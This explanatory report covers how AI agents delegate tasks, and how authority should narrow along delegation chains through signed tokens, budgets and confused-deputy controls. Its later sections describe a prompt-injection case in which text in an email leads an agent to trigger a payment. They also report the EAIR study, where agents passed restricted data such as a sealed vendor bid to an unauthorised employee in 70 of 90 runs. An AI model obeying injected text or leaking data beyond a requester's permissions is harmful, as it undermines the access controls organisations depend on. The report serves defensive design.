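# Capability attestation before AI agents delegate tasks: can an agent pass on a task it could not perform itself?

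## What does an agent hand over when it delegates a task?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. Agents increasingly delegate, or pass parts of their work to other agents, many of which belong to other companies. Capability attestation is a safeguard in which someone other than the receiving agent tests what that agent can do and signs the result before the task is handed over. It matters most when the delegating agent could not have done the task itself, because it is then badly placed to judge the work it gets back.

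The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent as a general-purpose model with access to tools, such as memory and a web browser, and scaffolding, the code that connects those tools to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists delegating to other agents as an ordinary agent activity, alongside creating files and acting on the web. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, holds that an agent must delegate when its objective needs abilities or resources beyond its own. On that view, an agent's inability to perform a task itself is the normal reason to delegate it.

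### A contract review in three hands

Suppose a company asks its planning agent to get a supplier contract reviewed before the company signs it. The company lets the agent read the contract store but not payroll. The agent is good at scheduling and summarising, but the contract falls under German law, and the agent cannot tell a valid German liability clause from an invalid one. So it delegates the review to a legal agent run by an outside firm. Parts of the contract need translating, and the legal agent delegates the translation to a third agent, run by yet another firm.

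In the first handover, the planning agent is the delegator and the legal agent is the delegate. In the second, the legal agent is the delegator. A series of handovers like this is a delegation chain, which Tomašev and colleagues write as A → B → C. They point out that A may have no agreement with C. Here, the company has an agreement only with the legal firm, which has its own agreement with the translation firm. The legal firm may prefer not to disclose its supplier, so the planning agent can depend on a translator without having its name.

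### How one agent calls another

A leading open standard for these calls is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google released in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts A2A and has an interest in promoting it. In *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), it reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that Huawei uses it to let its phone assistant, Celia, hand long-running tasks to agents inside apps. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected only 310 published A2A agent descriptions. Both findings could be right if most agents run inside company networks and platforms, where a scan of public domains would miss them. But agents that delegate to unfamiliar agents on the open web still seem rare.

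Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects. The agent card is a machine-readable description of an agent. The task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state. Messages carry text or data between the two sides, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. (A separate standard, the Model Context Protocol or MCP, covers the connection between an agent and its tools.)

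In the contract example a call runs like this:

1. The planning agent obtains the legal agent's address, from a registry, from its own configuration, or by trying the fixed path where A2A agents publish their cards.
2. It fetches the card, and the card's free text goes into the planning agent's context window, the text its model reads when it makes a decision.
3. The model decides whether this agent suits the job. No human has to look at the card.
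4. The planning agent sends a message with the request. The legal agent can open a task and report its state as it goes: working, waiting for more input, completed, failed or rejected.
5. The legal agent returns the review as an artifact.

The planning agent never sees how the legal agent works. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol, identifies this "opaque execution" as a central design principle. It lets rival firms cooperate without exposing their models, tools or prompts, but it also leaves a delegator with no built-in way to check what a delegate does with the task or the data that comes with it.

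That leaves the card as the main thing a newcomer has to go on. Here is one for the legal agent, without its network address and file formats:

```json
{
  "name": "Contract Review Agent",
  "description": "Reviews commercial contracts",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "skills": [{
    "id": "review_de",
    "name": "German contract review",
    "description": "Finds invalid clauses under German law",
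    "tags": ["contracts", "german-law"],
    "examples": ["Is this liability clause valid?"]
  }]
}
```

A full card has up to 14 top-level fields, eight of them required. The choice of delegate depends mostly on the skills list, whose examples Ghumare describes as "closer to product copy than to documentation". Google Cloud's field-by-field reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, defines skills as behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at". The skill entry has fields for a name, a description, keywords, sample requests and file types, but none for a success rate.

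The card also does not list what the agent is permitted to do. Its security fields specify how the planning agent must identify itself before the legal agent will accept a request. Storyteq's *Agent contract specification*, which documents a platform that routes work using these cards, states that the card omits the tools an agent may call and the permissions it holds. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) explains that designers meant such descriptions for finding agents and routing work to them, not for enforcement.

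### The trouble with the word "capability"

The "capabilities" field in the card above covers protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream progress updates, and is unrelated to contract law. This is the least harmful of the word's three meanings in writing about agents.

In computer security, a capability is a permission. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which concerns a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked security proofs, defines it in the standard way, as an unforgeable reference to an object bundled with rights to use that object. A program that holds the reference may act on the object, whether or not it will do so competently. AI researchers mostly use the word to mean an ability. In *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a capability is something a system can do, such as recognising speech or querying a database.

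Tomašev and colleagues use "capability" in both senses in one paper. They want delegators to match tasks to the capabilities of delegates, meaning their skills, and they propose "Delegation Capability Tokens", which restrict access to files and services. Holding such a token doesn't prove that an agent has the skill to do a task.

This report uses *authority* and *ability* in place of "capability", which can mean either. *Authority* is what an agent is allowed to do, including which actions it may take, on which resources, until when and up to what limit. *Ability* is what an agent can do, stated as how often it succeeds at a kind of task. If a legal agent found every invalid clause in 90 out of 100 test contracts, its ability at that kind of review would be roughly 90 per cent, but the result wouldn't show how well it would do on tax law. The report keeps "capability" only in set terms.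 A *capability token*, a term from security, is an unforgeable credential that carries a stated piece of authority. *Capability claims* and *capability attestations* are about ability.

### The task, the authority and the belief

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as splitting up work and transferring authority and responsibility, with some mechanism for establishing trust between the parties. In the contract review, delegation involves a task, some authority to carry it out, and a belief about the delegate.

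The task is the request itself, in this example to review a contract under German law, list the clauses that would not hold up and answer by Friday. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) takes its account of delegation from contract law, where delegation means transferring a duty and involves a delegator, a delegate and an obligee, the party entitled to the performance. Here the company is the obligee. Responsibility follows the chain of agreements. If a mistranslation ruins the review, Tomašev and colleagues would have the company hold the legal firm liable, and the firm could then pursue the translators.

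The legal agent cannot open the contract with a request alone. It also needs authority, and a vague "help with our contracts" would grant too much. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that every grant name the resource, the permitted operation, any limits on values, an expiry time, whether the holder may pass the grant on, and what approval it requires. Here the grant might let the legal agent read, but not change, one contract until Friday evening and pass that access on once, for translation. Under a rule called attenuation, each handover may keep or narrow authority but never widen it. The translation agent would get less authority than the legal agent, perhaps access to only the pages it has to translate.

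The belief differs in kind because it stays with the delegator. Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that a delegate can carry out a task within its explicit constraints and in line with its implicit intent. They distinguish trust from reputation, which is the public record of an agent's past work. An agent with a good reputation may still fall short of what one delegator demands for a high-stakes job. Trust in this sense covers intent as well as ability, but ability is the part a test can measure most directly. Trust also doesn't automatically extend along a chain of delegation. The planning agent has a view of the legal agent, and the legal agent has a view of the translator, but the planning agent relies on a translation about which it has no view.

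The planning agent can base its belief on a capability claim or a capability attestation. A *capability claim* is an agent's own unchecked statement of its ability, such as the skill entry in the card. Lotfi and colleagues note that every field of an A2A skill is self-asserted. A provider can sign the card, but the signature only establishes who published the words and that nobody has altered them since, so the claim may still be exaggerated. A *capability attestation* is a signed statement of ability that points to evidence someone other than the agent can check. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed A2A extension for verifying claims, makes the same distinction, grading an agent's self-description as weak grounding and a third party's test as strong. *AgentDID* (2026) includes a sample credential of the stronger kind. It gives an agent 0.785 out of 1 on a named version of the benchmark AgentBench,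 with the issuer's signature, a link to the test report and a digital fingerprint of the data. Its sub-scores cover such things as planning and web shopping, so even this credential would be little help to a planning agent looking for a German lawyer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a credential specifically for translating legal documents, which would be a closer fit for the third agent in the chain.

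### Two ways of being unable

"A task it could not perform itself" can mean a task that the agent lacks the authority to do or one that it lacks the ability to do. Suppose the contract ties the supplier's fees to the wages that the company pays its own staff. Checking the fee clause requires payroll data. The planning agent could make the comparison in seconds, but the company does not let it see the figures. The agent has unrestricted access to the liability clause but cannot say whether a German court would uphold it.

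| Part of the review | May the planning agent do it? | Can it do it well? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the contract | Yes | Yes |
| Check the fee clause against payroll | No | Yes |
| Judge the liability clause under German law | Yes | No |
| Judge whether the wages in payroll satisfy German labour law | No | No |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a case much like the fee clause, in which a research agent can write a valid order to a stockbroker but isn't permitted to place it. Under the paper's rule, neither technical ability nor an assigned role ever adds to an agent's authority. The paper models ability as the set of actions an agent can produce. This works for a broker's order, which is either well-formed or not. It is too coarse for a legal review, because almost any modern agent can produce something that looks like a review,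 and what matters is how often the review is right.

Ibrahim and Li describe authorization as determining whether a given party may perform a given action on a given resource. The company decides this and can change the answer by editing a record. It cannot grant ability that way, so someone has to estimate ability from trials, with some error. A lack of ability is also harder to notice. The payroll system should refuse an agent that lacks permission, but an agent that lacks skill may well return a fluent, confident review with a mistake in it. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and that A2A accepts a task marked "completed" without further verification.

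Whether the planning agent may pass on the task therefore needs a separate answer for each clause. With the fee clause, the worry is that asking an agent with payroll access to look up the wages would get round a restriction the company imposed deliberately. With the liability clause, nobody has forbidden anything, and a sensible person would also go to a specialist, but it is hard for an agent that knows no German law to tell whether it has found one. The labour-law question in the table raises both problems, and solving one does not solve the other, since even a spotless record in German labour law would not entitle the legal agent to open payroll.

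## Why can delegated authority not exceed the delegator's own?

The planning agent cannot give the legal agent access to payroll, because it does not have that access itself. Lawyers call this principle *nemo dat quod non habet*, "nobody gives what they do not have". It comes from property law. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle does not normally become its owner, because the thief never owned it.

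*Delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate", sounds similar to *nemo dat* but concerns whether someone who has received a power may pass it on at all. Parliament had given Britain's National Dock Labour Board the power to dismiss dock workers, and a committee dismissed one worker on the board's behalf. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1956), the House of Lords held that dismissal void because Parliament had not allowed anyone to pass the power on. The dismissal did not conflict with *nemo dat*, since the committee had used no more power than the board had.

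The ban on delegating has become more like a default rule. Under section 190 of the Indian Contract Act 1872, an agent may not delegate work it undertook to do personally, unless trade custom or the nature of the job allows it. Under Catholic canon law, someone with executive power delegated by the Holy See may delegate it further unless the grant rules that out, but the next person needs express permission to pass it on again.

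An agent can break either rule without breaking the other. If the planning agent promised the legal agent access to payroll that it lacked itself, it would violate *nemo dat*, even if it was allowed to delegate. If the legal agent shared the contract with a translator against the company's instructions, it would violate *delegatus non potest delegare*, even if the translator could see only one page. Designers of computer systems mostly treat *nemo dat* as a fixed rule and permission to delegate further as a setting.

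### The subset rule

In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities, which in computer security are unforgeable references. Mark Miller later developed the object-capability model, which includes the principle of least authority, that each program should get only the access its job requires. A program in such a system can pass on only references it holds, so it cannot create new authority. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, traces this history and applies this property, "no authority amplification", which is one of the model's main results, to add-on skills for AI agents. Bhardwaj proves that a properly confined skill can never acquire more than the permissions it declares and whatever it can reach through them.

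For a delegation chain, the rule is:

**authority of child ⊆ authority of parent**

Authority here is a set of permitted acts, such as "read contract 17 before 18:00 on Friday". The symbol ⊆ means that every act in the child's set is also in the parent's. One line of induction extends the rule to a chain of any length:

**If Aₖ ⊆ A₀ and Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ, then Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ A₀.**

Let A₀ be what the company permits the planning agent to do, A₁ what the legal agent may do and A₂ what the translation agent may do. A₁ lies within A₀ and A₂ lies within A₁, so A₂ lies within A₀. The same reasoning applies to any agent the translation agent hires. The company can therefore limit agents it has never heard of without approving each one, but only if no agent passes on more authority than it has.

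One way to ensure this is to take the calculation away from the agents. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has infrastructure outside the AI model compute each agent's scope as the overlap between the delegator's scope and the scope of the delegate's role. If the legal agent's role usually includes payroll but the planning agent's scope does not, payroll drops out of the overlap. The formula for combining two scopes is:

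**S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

R is the set of resources, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the combinations of actions that the agent must not perform together. The first three include only what both scopes allow. X includes the prohibitions from both scopes, because adding prohibitions reduces the agent's authority.

*L3M* (2026) presents a runtime for agents that spawn child agents, with machine-checked proofs that each child's grant lies within its parent's. A child also receives access to its parent's "refs", pointers to the parent's stored work, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. Even the root agent's direct children can therefore exceed its stored grant, so induction on stored grants alone fails. The correct theorem limits each descendant to the root's grant plus every ancestor's refs and mail. A checker has to compare the child with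 everything the parent can actually use, including things that nobody wrote down as a permission.

### The rule applied to the contract

In the contract review, authority has four parts that can each stay the same or shrink at a handover:

| | Planning agent | Legal agent | Translation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Read | Read | Read |
| Resource | All supplier contracts | One contract | Six pages of that contract |
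| Expiry | End of the month | Friday, 18:00 | Thursday, 12:00 |
| Further handovers permitted | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Delegated authority must stay within the delegator's own in every row. If the translation agent asks to write comments in the file, the legal agent must refuse, because that action is wider than the legal agent's own grant allows, even though the translation agent sees far fewer pages. The legal agent's access ends on Friday, so it cannot give the translation agent access until Monday. If the legal agent needs access over the weekend, the planning agent can issue a new grant that lasts until Monday, because the planning agent's own access runs to the end of the month.

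The last row is the machine version of *delegatus non potest delegare*, the rule that a delegate cannot delegate. When the translation agent has no handovers left, it may not share its access with a proofreading agent, even if the proofreader would get exactly the same six pages.

Alan Karp, a veteran of capability-based security, thinks systems should not block such handovers. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026), he describes a limit of three handovers that suits everyone until one company adds a security countersignature to its process, which breaks the service. In his better example, a program may query and update a database but has no handovers left, and it needs to run a query using software that it only half trusts. Passing on the query permission alone would be safe, but the limit rules that out, so the program may hand over its full credential instead. The software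 can then also change the database, and the logs no longer distinguish its actions from the program's. Karp prefers a policy that asks delegates not to delegate, lets them give a reason for an exception and records it.

This is a strong argument against tight depth limits, but not against the subset rule, since Karp's complaint is that the limit stops people from narrowing authority. Depth limits are also hard to enforce on information. The translation agent can paste its six pages into a message to the proofreader, and the proofreader then needs no access to the contract store. The weakness of Karp's alternative is that it relies on good faith. He writes that most people want to obey a policy unless it keeps them from doing their job. That may be true of people, but an agent acting on an attacker's hidden instructions won't honestly request an exception.

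### How signed tokens carry the rule down a chain

The contract store receives a request from a translation agent it has never dealt with. A chain of signed tokens lets the store check that the company's permission was passed down to this agent and that nobody widened it on the way. Only the holder of a private key can make a digital signature with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature.

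Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe one such system, which sits between agents and their tools. The process has four steps:

1. **Issue.** An agent proposes an action. A policy engine, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, checks the proposal against rules written in advance. If it passes, the engine signs a capability token that names the agent, the action, the resource, the session, the declared purpose, an expiry time and the number of calls allowed.
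2. **Narrow.** To delegate, the agent derives a child token from its own. The child token names the delegator, the delegate and the parent token, along with how many more handovers may follow.
3. **Sign.** The delegator signs every field of the child token except the signature itself. The next delegate can repeat the process.
4. **Verify from leaf to root.** The last agent presents its token to a gateway in front of the tool. Starting from that token, the gateway checks each delegator's signature, compares each token with a record of its parent's limits, and confirms that nobody has cancelled it. At the root it checks the policy engine's own signature. One failure anywhere invalidates the whole chain.

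The comparison in the fourth step uses this rule, where the marked letters belong to the child:

**a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d**

The action *a* and resource *r* must stay the same. The call budget *b* and expiry *e* may stay the same or fall. The number of remaining handovers *d* must fall every time, so no chain can go on forever.

This is stricter than the subset rule. The legal agent could not narrow its access from one contract to six pages, because that would change the resource. It would need the policy engine to issue a separate token for those pages. The restriction is inconvenient, but it makes the check very simple, because a computer only has to test whether two resource names are identical. Nobody has to specify that "pages 4 to 9" are part of "contract 17".

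Tokens govern access to tools, not messages between agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao let agents exchange messages freely, but an agent that receives information still needs its own authority to access an outside resource.

In controlled tests, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or to reuse it in an unrelated session. Checks on a three-level chain took a median of 151.4 microseconds, so speed is no obstacle. But nine attempts is a small sample, and the system's own developers designed them all. The paper's larger experiments mostly concern single agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to redirect an agent, AGENTCAP cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.23 per cent to zero, but it also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 7.2 percentage points. That is good evidence for checking tool calls outside the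 model, but not for how well the system handles long delegation chains. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also leave delegation between independently run agents to future work, so their results may not apply to the contract review, which involves three separate organisations.

### One issuer instead of many signers

Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, takes a more centralised approach. Despite the word "attestation" in its name, ACAP deals with authority and does not test anyone's ability. A single issuer signs every token in the chain. When the legal agent wants to hire the translator, it sends the issuer its own token and the permissions it wants to pass on. The issuer then:

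- checks the signature and expiry of the parent token;
- tests whether the requested permissions are a subset of the parent's;
- confirms that the parent is fewer than ten handovers from the root;
- sets the child's expiry to the requested time or the parent's expiry, whichever comes first;
- signs a new token that lists the identifiers of all its ancestors.

Each permission has the form `resource:action`. Suppose the legal agent holds `contract_17:read` and `contract_18:read`. The issuer would treat requests from it as follows:

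| Permission requested for the translator | Result |
|---|---|
| `contract_17:read` | Accepted |
| `contract_17:write` | Rejected, because the action is wider |
| `payroll:read` | Rejected, because the parent lacks the resource |

An asterisk matches anything, but only when it replaces a whole resource or action. The issuer cannot determine that `contract_store` contains `contract_17`, so a parent with `contract_store:read` cannot pass on `contract_17:read`. The company could list every contract separately or, more easily, grant `*:read`, but that would also let the agent read payroll. The subset test would work correctly but would not prevent this, because the mistake was in the root grant.

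The two designs also differ in who makes the comparison. An ACAP verifier checks that the token's signature is valid, that it has not expired, that nobody has revoked it and that the list of ancestors has the right length and ends with the token itself. It doesn't compare the token's permissions with the parent's. The issuer does that at delegation, and everyone downstream relies on the issuer having done it properly. If a bug in the issuer let `payroll:read` through, the token would pass verification. AGENTCAP's gateway repeats the comparison at every hop, so it would catch a delegator that granted more permissions than it had.

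In return, ACAP keeps verification short and gives one party a complete record of the chain. Every token also carries a fingerprint of the human instruction that started the work. No delegate can change this fingerprint, so a verifier can use it to confirm that the translator's token descends from the request to review this contract. But the company, the legal firm and the translation firm would all have to trust the same issuer, and the legal agent could not delegate while that issuer was offline. ACAP also fixes the limit at ten handovers, and the draft has no field in which the company could lower it to one.

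### What OAuth token exchange leaves unenforced

Most companies already use OAuth, the standard that lets one application reach a user's data in another without the user's password. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, usually known as RFC 8693, sets out how a program can trade one token for another at an authorization server. The new token can name both the person whose rights are in use and the program now using them. By the end of the contract review, it might contain this:

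```json
{
  "sub": "buyer@company.example",
  "scope": "contracts.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translation-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "legal-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

"Sub" identifies the subject, an employee in the purchasing department, and "act" identifies the actor. The nested actors record the history of the delegation, from the current requester on the outside to the earliest actor at the deepest level. But under RFC 8693, the contract store must base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". So if the company distrusted the legal firm, the contract store could not use the firm's place in the history as a reason to refuse the translator.

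The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It mentions that as one possible result, but leaves the decision to the authorization server's policy. It doesn't link the two tokens' lifetimes or cap the number of handovers either. An optional field called "may_act" can name who is allowed to act for whom. This addresses *delegatus non potest delegare*, the question of whether an agent may step in at all, but doesn't limit how much authority the agent gets.

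None of this makes token exchange inherently insecure. A company can and should configure its authorization server to refuse every request for wider access, but an outsider who sees the token cannot tell whether the server did so. Yakung warns that a child agent could take its parent's token to a different authorization server and ask for more. Muruaga notes more generally that recording a delegation chain does not attenuate the authority passed along it. Ibrahim and Li object on practical grounds that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance.

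### Two children with $100 each

Suppose the company allows the planning agent to spend $100 on outside reviews. The agent hires a legal agent and a tax agent and gives each a $100 limit. Each delegation obeys the subset rule because neither limit is higher than the planning agent's, but together the two agents can spend $200.

The total grows quickly with each level of delegation. If the planning agent hired ten agents and each of those hired ten more, the hundred agents at the bottom could spend $10,000 between them, even though each agent's limit would still be $100. The induction correctly proves that no agent may do anything its ancestors could not do, but it doesn't bound the total of what all the agents do together. This matters for spending, because a dollar can be spent only once, but not for reading, because two agents can read the same contract without using it up.

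Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, identify a gap in systems that only narrow permissions: two children may hold the same right when only one of them can use it. AGENTCAP's budget rule, b′ ≤ b, compares each child's budget with its parent's but doesn't add up the children's budgets. ACAP has no budget field. Production systems do overspend in one way or another, and Zhu and Wang cite an earlier catalogue of 63 budget overruns.

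One remedy is to divide the budget, so that a parent gives away what it allocates:

**parent's own spending + sum of children's budgets ≤ parent's budget**

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this keeps the whole tree within the root's budget. The proof works from the bottom up. An agent with no children spends no more than its own budget. If an agent has children, their spending is at most the sum of the budgets it gave them. The rule keeps the agent's spending and its children's, taken together, within the agent's own budget, and the same reasoning applies to its parent. The paper's system checks the allocation in one pass, before any agent calls a model.

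*Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, implements division directly by subtracting whatever a child receives from the parent's allowance. An early version broke this limit by accepting negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could allocate −$50 to a child and end up with $150. The developers fixed this in the next version. *L3M* treats a child's budget as a loan. The runtime refuses the loan if the parent has too little left, and returns it when the child finishes.

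Dividing a budget can be wasteful. If the legal agent and the tax agent get $50 each, the legal agent might use only $20 while the tax agent stops work because it needs another $10. A central counter avoids this by letting both agents draw on the same $100 and blocking any payment that would take the total over the limit. But each agent must be able to reach the counter before it pays. Zhu and Wang prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If a network failure separates two groups of agents, allowing both to spend the same unallocated dollar creates a risk that both will. Agents that need to pay while disconnected must therefore receive their own share in advance. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, combines the methods by reserving the child's limit from the parent's remaining budget and charging every payment by the child to the parent.

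### When the payment arrives late

Even a correctly divided budget can be overspent when messages get lost. Zhu and Wang give the example of a coordinator that may make two payments and allots one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the confirmation never arrives. After a while the system assumes that A has failed and returns its allowance to the coordinator, and B uses it to make a second payment. A's original payment then goes through, so three payments are made when only two were allowed, even though every allocation looked right at the time.

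The proposed solution is to keep the money reserved until someone has authenticated proof of what happened to the payment. A timeout does not count as proof. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the system writes the money off and does not let anyone spend it again. This protects the budget but may make some of it unusable.

The cost of using AI models raises a similar problem. *Agent Contracts* (2026) divides a budget among child agents so that their combined limits do not exceed the original. But Zhu and Wang point out that its monitor checks spending only between actions, so a single expensive call can exceed the limit before the monitor records its cost. Zhu and Wang instead reserve the maximum possible charge before each call, though this ties up money that most calls will not need.

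Non-financial permissions can also add up. An agent that may read confidential documents and may send outside email can combine the two to leak the documents, even though each action and each part of the delegation is within its authority. Muruaga handles this with the list of prohibited combinations, which the system checks against everything that has already happened in the session. To test it, Muruaga assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model and inserted the harmful tool call directly. The success rate of data theft in AgentDojo fell to zero, from between 75 and 100 per cent depending on the domain. The system also blocked some legitimate work, which lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The protection works only if somebody has listed the dangerous combination in advance.

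### What standards bodies have adopted

The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted RFC 8693 in January 2020. Several people have since proposed ways to fill its gaps. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and each version lasts at most six months, so the existence of a draft does not mean that the IETF endorses it. These are all individual proposals:

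- ACAP, from March 2026, is the proposal here with an explicit subset test at each handover. That version expired on 27 September.
- *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) would add a verifiable record of each handover to a token. The March version expired on 18 September.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent format for the "act" field across several kinds of token. The April version expired on 1 November.
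- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out six ways to preserve and check the path of a delegation. Some reveal the full chain and others only part of it, which might suit a legal firm that wants to keep its translator's name private. The June version runs until 17 December.

The IETF has also discussed whether to start work on tracing what agents do for their users. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session on the subject in May. The IETF declined the request in July, but an AUDIT session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco as a "birds of a feather" meeting, the format the IETF uses to gauge interest in new work. Flanagan (2026), who was there, reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants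 discussed the issues but did not adopt a standard. At a joint session of two working groups, participants considered whether an OAuth identifier refers to a program or to one running copy of it. The answer affects delegation because an agent may create several copies of itself and give each a different job.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun a series of non-binding staff blog posts on agent identity, authentication and authorization. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), appeared on 27 August and argues for a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), co-written with Fisher and two others, followed on 27 October.

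AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity and discovery tools for agents, has gone further in software. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* explains that an administrator can already decide which tools an agent may call and which calls need a person's approval. The system checks this policy at every call, so a change can take effect immediately. However, these are standing permissions attached to the agent rather than to a task. An AGNTCY working group is still specifying a token that covers one task, narrows at every handover and expires when the task ends.

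Since version 1.0 of the A2A protocol, released in March 2026, an agent can pause a task and report that it needs authorization. If the legal agent discovers that it needs payroll data, its request can go back through the planning agent to a person at the company, who may have the authority that the planning agent lacks. But A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it.

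An A2A request also has no field that names the skill or operation the caller wants, so the legal agent has to work this out from ordinary text. AGNTCY can check a named tool when the legal agent tries to open a file, but it has nothing definite to check when the planning agent first sends the job. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller would declare the operation and the resources involved. The declaration could only narrow what the caller was already allowed to do. Otherwise the planning agent could get access to payroll just by writing "payroll" in the new field.

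## May an agent without permission ask an agent that has it?

The company does not let the planning agent read payroll files, and the subset rule stops other agents from granting access they lack themselves. But the company has a payroll agent that reads them, and the planning agent could ask it what the warehouse staff earn. If the payroll agent replied with the figures, no token would have changed and the payroll agent would have stayed within its own permissions, but the planning agent would have data that the company meant to keep from it.

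In computer security, a program in the payroll agent's position is called a *confused deputy*. It has high authority, and someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them.

### The compiler that erased the bills

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, including the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

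The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to the system directory, but some people may have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using:

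**compiler's authority = customer's authority ∪ licence for the system directory**

The symbol ∪ means that the compiler could do anything that either source allowed. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats", choosing one source of authority before it opened a file. Some programs soon needed more than two sources. Hardy came to prefer capabilities in the security sense, where the customer passes the compiler a reference that both identifies the output file and carries permission to write to it. A customer without permission to write to the billing file has no such reference to pass.

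The customer had no right to write to the statistics file or the billing file, yet the compiler wrote to both. Only the write to the billing file was wrong, because the customer chose that file. The compiler's developers had fixed the name of the statistics file in the code, so the compiler properly wrote there on every customer's run.

### From file names to messages

In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the same failure between AI agents. An agent without permission asks one that has it, and the second accepts the request as legitimate. They consider agents built on language models especially susceptible, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

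*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences from Hardy's case. An agent's decision depends on its prompt and can vary from run to run. Authority is spread across people, agents and services. And the harmful request may arrive as text inside a document instead of an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed it only to read. The finance agent's payment tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who is calling but has no way to detect that the request began in a stranger's email.

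Attenuation, the rule that authority may only narrow at each handover, would not stop this payment if the finance agent held the credential in its own right, because that authority was never handed down the chain. Besides attenuation, Reid and colleagues recommend checking authorization again at every privileged action, which could have caught the payment, and never treating another agent's output as proof of authorization.

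Developers often have to add permission checks themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public source code of three widely used agent toolkits. All three control which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the specific values in a call are permitted. An attacker's account number has the same valid format as a supplier's, so it passes. The audit covers default settings and did not test any live product, so it doesn't show how often this causes harm.

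### Seventy leaks in ninety runs

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do with such requests when nobody is attacking them. The researchers, from Microsoft, LMU Munich and the University of Notre Dame, built five simulated office workflows with working tools, written policies, permissions and records. Software logged every message and tool call so the researchers could trace where a rule failed. They ran each workflow with ten models from a pool covering seven vendors, and analysed 1,158 runs. Two of the workflows test permissions directly, one through delegation and the other through a shared spending limit.

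The delegation experiment has four steps:

1. An employee asks an assistant a legitimate planning question, such as whether a project has its budget for the next quarter. The employee never asks for confidential data.
2. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it delegates the question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security.
3. The specialist looks up the full record, which includes four fields that the employee may not see.
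4. The specialist writes a reply, and the assistant uses it to answer the employee.

Each model did this three times in each of the three departments, for 90 runs in total. A separate model judged whether the final answer revealed a protected field and had to quote the words that did so. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 runs, or 77.8 per cent. In one finance case, an employee called Alex could see six fields about a project, including its owner and its public budget status. The specialist gave the assistant four more, including a sealed vendor bid of $2,437,910, and the assistant passed all four on to Alex.

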